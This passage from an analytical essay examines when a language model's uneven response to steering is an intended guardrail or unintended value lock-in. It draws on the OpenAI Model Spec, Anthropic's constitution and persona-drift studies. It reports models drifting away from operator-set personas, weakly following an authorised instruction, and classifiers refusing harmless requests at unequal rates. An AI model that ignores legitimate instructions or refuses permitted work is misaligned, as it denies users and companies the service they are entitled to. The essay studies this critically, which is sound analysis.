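To test for anchoring, the researcher takes the two copies with opposite leanings and runs preference optimisation on each with a weak and a strong penalty, producing four more models. All four use the same preference pairs, and 70% of the labels favour security, since the training objective has no finite optimum when labels are unanimous. Training should continue until the results stop changing, so that the researcher doesn't mistake an unfinished run for anchoring.

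More than one cause could be at work. SFT data might create an asymmetry that a strong penalty then preserves, in which case the results would support both data imbalance and anchoring. Refusals could also hide an effect of the data if the model declines to answer the questions on which it is hardest to steer.

With 640 conversations of 20 turns for each of the eight models, the second round would produce about 102,000 replies, not counting answers to test questions. Reani and colleagues generated 90,000 for their study of personas, so it is feasible to test for differences as large as the one in the worked example.

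## Intended guardrail or unintended lock-in

Retraining copies of a model can show what caused an asymmetry, but not whether the developer should remove it. For example, the same safety examples in the training data might make a model resist both a sadistic persona and a harmless instruction to favour security. Only the resistance to the harmless instruction would be a fault.

### Two definitions and the cases between them

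A guardrail is resistance to steering that the developer intended and can justify. Intention alone isn't enough, since a company could deliberately train its model to resist requests to criticize the company.

Value lock-in occurs when a model has a value leaning that nobody chose and that authorised users or developers find hard to change. The word "authorised" excludes people who have no right to change the behaviour, such as a customer trying to override the settings of the company that runs the assistant. A leaning that disappears when the system prompt asks for something else may be an unwanted bias, but it isn't locked in. For example, the weak effect of the one-line instruction on the careers assistant would be only a nuisance if a longer instruction or a few worked examples moved the assistant as far toward security as the company wanted.

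A leaning is weakly locked in if users, including companies that build products on the model, can't change it with the tools they have. It is strongly locked in if the developer can't change it either, even by retraining. Weak lock-in depends on the tools the product offers as well as on the network. When OpenAI closed fine-tuning to new customers, any leaning that prompts can't change became weakly locked in for those customers, although the models had not changed.

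Strong lock-in is harder to establish because a developer has many more options. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in June 2025 the company withdrew an o4-mini update less than a week after deploying it. The update was meant to improve response length, but automated monitoring found an increase in flagged content. Returning to an older version removes a new problem, but not a leaning that every earlier version shared. The elasticity experiments suggest that some trained behaviour tends to come back. But Gemini's date confusion was not strong lock-in, because Google DeepMind's team could remove it by replacing some training examples.

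### Lock-in across a society

In an older sense, "lock-in" means that one set of values becomes dominant across a whole society and stays that way for a very long time. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that language models could cause this through a feedback loop. A model learns beliefs from people and repeats them to its users, who become more confident in them. The next version then learns from those users. The users are double counting, because they treat the model as an independent source when it is partly repeating what they and others told it.

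Their mathematical version has one AI and N − 1 people, who all keep measuring some unknown quantity with random error. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂, where a weight of 1 means "as trustworthy as my own". The group ends up certain of a false answer if:

(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂ > 1

The left side is how much confidence each person gets back, per unit gained, after one pass through the AI. Suppose 100 people each gain one unit of confidence. If both weights are 0.05, the AI gains 5 units and returns 0.25 to each person. The next pass returns about 0.06, and the feedback dies out. If both weights are 0.2, each person gets back 4 units, then 16, and early measurement errors grow faster than new evidence can correct them. With 100 people, this growth occurs when both weights are just above 0.1. However, Qiu and colleagues note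 that people tend to give each member of a larger group less weight, so a large population does not automatically cross the threshold.

They also simulated the loop in ordinary language, using one hundred agents all played by GPT-4.1-Nano. The agents held opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum and repeatedly consulted an "authority" that in fact summarised their own views. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the opinion range. The agents received instructions about how much to trust the authority but no new evidence about the topic, so the simulation shows how the loop could work rather than how people would behave.

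The evidence from real users is mixed. In about 838,000 conversations from WildChat, the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in people's messages fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at each of three switches to a new model version. A separate analysis of the heaviest users found effects in the same direction on all six measures, but only two were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and aren't certain what caused the drops. Messages could also become less varied because people use chatbots for different things, even if their values haven't changed.

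The theory doesn't account for a model being easier to steer in some directions than in others, so in the theory chance errors determine which false belief prevails. A model that responded more readily to appeals to independence than to appeals to security would probably bias the outcome, but nobody has tested this. A society could also converge around a perfectly steerable model if few people bothered to steer it.

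### What the developers have written down

To tell whether an asymmetry is intended, the obvious place to start is the developer's own documents. In its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) assigns each rule to one of five levels of authority: root, system, developer, user and guideline. The October 2025 version includes these:

| Rule or default | Level | Who can override it in a conversation |
|---|---|---|
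| No hateful content about protected groups | Root | Nobody |
| No support for violent extremism | Root | Nobody |
| No preference based on irrelevant demographic details | Root | Nobody |
| An objective point of view | User | Developers and users, explicitly |
| No gratuitous abuse | User | Developers and users, explicitly |
| Warmth | Guideline | Developers and users, even through context alone |

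OpenAI has revised the Spec since then, but its summaries of the December 2025 and August 2026 updates mention no changes to these levels.

Some of the fixed rules are asymmetric by design. A model must refuse to write a recruitment pamphlet for ISIS, but it may explain how such pamphlets work and suggest messages to counter them. On ordinary political disagreements, OpenAI wants the model to be equally willing to argue for each side. For example, the model should be neutral by default about taxes on the wealthy, but should generally argue for any position when asked. The Spec's examples of acceptable answers include an argument that Stalin was a good leader, which acknowledges the millions of deaths, and a reply opposing affirmative action because a developer asked for that viewpoint. If an OpenAI model followed left-wing instructions about tax more readily than right-wing ones, it would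 be going against OpenAI's stated intention.

The careers assistant is a subtler case. OpenAI tells its models to assume, without evidence otherwise, that users have a weak preference for self-actualisation. This could help explain why a model recommends the freer job more often. If so, that baseline is partly intentional. But the Spec also says such assumptions must never override instructions, so they don't justify a weak response when a company asks the model to favour security.

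OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why overriding a model's objectivity requires an explicit instruction, while changing its tone does not. The company doesn't want the model's factual stance to drift unnoticed. A model that ignores vague hearsay about which answer is better is therefore behaving as intended, provided it does so whichever side the hearsay favours.

A public target also helps people tell whether a behaviour is what OpenAI calls "a bug or a feature". The company acknowledges that its models don't fully match the Spec, partly because training can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour or generalise in unexpected ways. It treats these accidental lessons as serious bugs and fixes them by changing either the behaviour or the Spec. Changing the Spec would turn an accidental leaning into a documented one, so a rule is better evidence of intention if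 it was public before the behaviour appeared.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well models follow the Model Spec. The tests are meant to cover as many of its statements as possible, with a few examples of each. A model could pass most of them and still respond unequally to opposite values, unless the examples come in matched pairs.

Anthropic relies less on rules. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, sets "hard constraints" on a few things Claude should never do, but mostly describes considerations for Claude to weigh, with reasons. In its announcement, Anthropic grants that rules are more predictable and easier to test, but argues that they can work badly in situations nobody anticipated. However, a judgement is harder for an auditor to check than a rule. Timoneda found that Claude answered strongly conservative users about abortion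 far more often than other users, and it is hard to tell from general principles whether Anthropic would endorse that difference.

In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany credits the constitution with making Anthropic more accountable. The constitution ranks priorities, gives examples, and discloses awkward points, such as that Anthropic's interests generally take precedence over users' interests. But Shany thinks the transparency could have been more meaningful.

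Anthropic expects parts of the constitution to look misguided in time and intends to revise it. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees that it is too early to make the document hard to amend. But he objects that it doesn't say who is in charge of changes or who must approve them. The essay suggests that Anthropic always consult Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the company, and the latest Claude Opus model, and announce publicly when it overrides either. A leaning that the developer can change is not strictly locked in, but users still need to know who has the authority to change it.

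Both companies also test for political even-handedness. According to Bućan and colleagues, OpenAI's evaluation has five measures, including political refusals, unequal coverage of different sides and emotional escalation. Anthropic's compares responses to paired prompts across several companies' models. These tests can show whether users on opposite sides get equally good answers, which is not quite the same as equal steerability. A model with a left-leaning baseline might have to move further from its usual answers to write a right-wing essay than a left-wing one, but if both essays are equally good, the difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants the essay.

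### Three labels for a provider's control

Reani and colleagues propose three labels for how a provider limits steering. Safety gating blocks harmful personas outright. Civility steering is softer pressure toward politeness, which they infer because the sarcastic persona faded. Affective default lock-in means that a neutral or distant style doesn't last, which they infer because the cold persona gradually warmed. They regard gating as protective and civility steering as understandable. Affective lock-in worries them more because a user may have good reasons to want emotional distance from a machine, especially when discussing money or health.

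The data give good evidence that models drift back toward warmth, but weak evidence that warmth is locked in. Late in the conversations, the cold persona was still at least 72% as far from the default as it had been early on, in all three models. So a single instruction at the start kept most of the requested coldness in place for the whole conversation.

The persona was also colder than the neutral style the argument is about. Its prompt described an emotionless, robotic character with a cold and distant tone. A model that moves from that tone toward ordinary professional reserve no longer fully follows the prompt, but it might still satisfy a patient who just wanted plain information.

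The human-likeness half of the measure of coldness is unreliable too. In a check against human raters, the scoring model's ratings of human-likeness had a correlation of 0.54 with theirs and an average error of 2 points on the seven-point scale, while the persona's scores rose by only 0.3 to 0.8 points over the conversations. Averaging thousands of replies removes random error, but not a consistent tendency to misjudge certain kinds of reply. The rise in empathic language, of 0.5 to 0.8 points, is more trustworthy because the model's ratings of it had a correlation of 0.97 with the human ratings and an average error of 0.4 points.

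Reani and colleagues treat a system prompt as the most control a user can have. But repeated reminders slowed a similar drift in Leins and colleagues' simulated students, and OpenAI has let users adjust ChatGPT's warmth in their settings since at least January 2026. Reani and colleagues tested neither reminders nor a warmth setting, so their experiment can't show that users had no other means of control.

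OpenAI's documents also make the distinction between civility steering and affective lock-in look less clear. OpenAI puts warmth at the lowest level of authority and lets users remove the default against abuse, for instance by asking for a comic insult about their own baldness. By that standard, GPT-4o-mini departed from its instructions both when its sarcasm faded and when its coldness did, though the model is older than this version of the Spec. The separate labels reflect a judgement about which persona deserves protection, and Reani and colleagues call the labels interpretive.

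Some of the warming may be a guardrail. The cold persona faded fastest in conversations about mental health. OpenAI requires a supportive response when a user seems to be at risk of suicide or self-harm, and because this is a root rule, an instruction to be cold can't override it.

A better test of weak lock-in would compare a professionally neutral persona with an unusually warm one, using reminders for both. If the neutral persona kept fading despite the reminders while the warm one lasted, users would have good reason to complain.

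### Five questions about an asymmetry

Five questions can help to classify an asymmetry:

1. Has the developer documented it and given a reason?
2. Does it prevent harm?
3. Does it spare legitimate requests?
4. Can the user see it?
5. Can an authorised party change it?

Documentation is evidence that the developer intended a behavior, while the questions about harm and legitimate requests test whether the behavior is justified. The last question tests for lock-in, and it must specify who would be making the change, since a good guardrail may be one that the developer can change but users can't. A mistake can do more harm when it is hard to notice, because a user who gets slightly slanted advice may never find out and so have no reason to look for help elsewhere, as they could after a refusal.

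The table applies the questions to four cases. The answers about documentation rely mainly on OpenAI's Spec, so they may differ for other companies' models.

| Question | Harmful persona | Cold persona | Political position | Stereotype about poor people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documented? | Yes | No, users may change warmth | The neutral default is, unequal steering is not | Partly |
| Prevents harm? | Yes | Sometimes, if a user is at risk | Only against violent extremism | Probably |
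| Spares legitimate requests? | Unclear for fiction | Partly | Partly | Probably |
| Visible? | Usually, as a refusal | Barely, because it is gradual | Rarely | Rarely |
| Changeable? | By the developer | Largely, by prompt | Largely, by prompt | Unknown |

Resistance to a harmful persona comes closest to a guardrail. The main uncertainty is whether models would also resist legitimate requests, such as a novelist's request for a cruel character, because Reani and colleagues tested only one message. Users also may not recognize the resistance, since they could mistake the block or error from DeepSeek's service for a technical fault. Gemini complied every time, so the guardrail was missing in that test, whatever Google intended.

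Bućan and colleagues found that libertarian views were harder to bring out in the models than authoritarian ones, and the models' starting points didn't explain the difference. This asymmetry has no obvious safety benefit. But both personas moved the models a long way, so this is an uneven response rather than lock-in.

A separate problem is that end users may not know when a developer has replaced the neutral default with a political position it chose, as OpenAI acknowledges. For its own products, such as ChatGPT, OpenAI has promised never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity. This promise does not cover other companies' chatbots.

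In the stereotype case from the audit by Blandfort and colleagues, models were easier to push away from blaming a poor person than toward it. OpenAI's fairness rule supports this result, because someone's wealth is irrelevant to who did something wrong in an ambiguous scene. The same rule counts against the models' preference, also found in that audit, for saving poor people over rich ones. Favouring the same group can therefore be justified in one setting and unfair in another, so the questions have to be asked about specific behaviours rather than a model's general attitude to a group.

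The careers assistant's weak response to the security instruction does badly on the first four questions. No document calls for it, and it prevents no obvious harm. It also gives cautious clients less of what the company asked for, and they have no way of noticing. Whether it is lock-in depends on how the assistant responds to longer instructions, worked examples and reminders.

### Side effects and lucky accidents

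Developers sometimes accept effects they foresee but do not want. Anthropic, for example, chose a policy for Fable 5.1's classifiers knowing that it would block some harmless requests.

Such an effect can count as an accepted side effect of a guardrail if the developer has measured it, disclosed it and looked for an alternative with fewer side effects. Such alternatives sometimes exist. Xue and colleagues greatly reduced one model's refusals of harmless requests by choosing different training examples, though it also refused somewhat fewer harmful ones. A developer may also foresee that a filter will block harmless requests without foreseeing that most of them will come from people who want security rather than independence. In that case, nobody chose the asymmetry, and a general warning that the filter blocks some harmless requests doesn't disclose it.

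Good effects can also be accidental. The resistance to blaming poor people may have come from a fairness policy, but it could be a by-product of the training text or of a general habit of caution. Most people would welcome this resistance, but if nobody chose it and it proves hard to remove, it meets the definition of value lock-in, which applies whether or not a leaning is good.

A helpful leaning that a model acquired by accident is still weak protection. If no developer knows about it, no one will test whether the next model still has it. A developer that discovers such a leaning can turn it into a guardrail by documenting it, explaining why it is worth keeping and adding a test for it. The explanation matters because a company could otherwise excuse any leaning by documenting it after the fact.

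### Should steering be symmetric?

The argument for symmetry comes from pluralism, the view that an AI system should serve people who hold different reasonable values. According to Bućan and colleagues, pluralism requires that authorised instructions can move a model's answers "predictably, symmetrically, and visibly". If a cautious person has to work harder than an adventurous one to get suitable advice, the model treats them unequally, even if it never refuses either of them.

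The concern grows with the number of users. Reani and colleagues cite Peter and Devlin's argument that centralised alignment gives a few institutions authority over what counts as knowledge and acceptable behaviour. OpenAI makes a related argument that if its models obeyed only instructions that seemed good for society, the company would be settling moral questions for a very large number of people.

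The argument for deliberate asymmetry is that steering a model in some directions is more dangerous than in others. A bully could easily misuse a model that was as easy to steer toward cruelty as toward kindness. Sometimes the person at risk is the user. In one of the Spec's examples, a user believes that television newscasters can read their thoughts, and OpenAI wants the model to acknowledge the experience without confirming the belief. Pressure to confirm it should have less effect than a request for a second opinion. People outside the conversation can also be harmed, such as a stalker's target, who never agreed to the stalker's instructions.

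A pluralist can accept all of this and reply that it justifies treating harmful and harmless requests differently, but not treating security and independence differently. But harmful requests may be more common under one of the two instructions. Suppose the phone assistant for parents receives 1,000 requests under each, and 100 of those under the security instruction are attempts to spy on someone, compared with 20 under the independence instruction. A perfect filter would refuse exactly those requests. Making the number of refusals equal would require either helping some people spy or refusing some harmless requests.

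It is fairer to compare refusal rates for harmless requests. If the assistant also refuses 90 of the 900 harmless security requests and 49 of the 980 harmless independence requests, the rates are 10% and 5%, and that gap needs a justification. Both sides could accept this standard, but someone has to decide which requests are harmless. If a language model decides, its bias could hide the gap, so people with different values should check a sample of its decisions.

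Another objection is that a perfectly steerable model might tell each person what they want to hear. Qiu and colleagues argue that personalising a model only replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. In their formula, a single user and an AI reach the threshold when λ₁ · λ₂ exceeds 1, so at least one of them must trust the other's belief more than its own. A model that adopts its user's opinions without being asked could meet that condition.

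Symmetric steerability doesn't require this kind of agreement, because it concerns how a model responds to deliberate steering. OpenAI requires an explicit instruction before a model gives up its objective stance, and allows the model to disagree politely as long as it respects the user's final decision. Likewise, if a user asks a careers assistant to put security first, it could recommend the steady job and still mention the freedom the user would be giving up.
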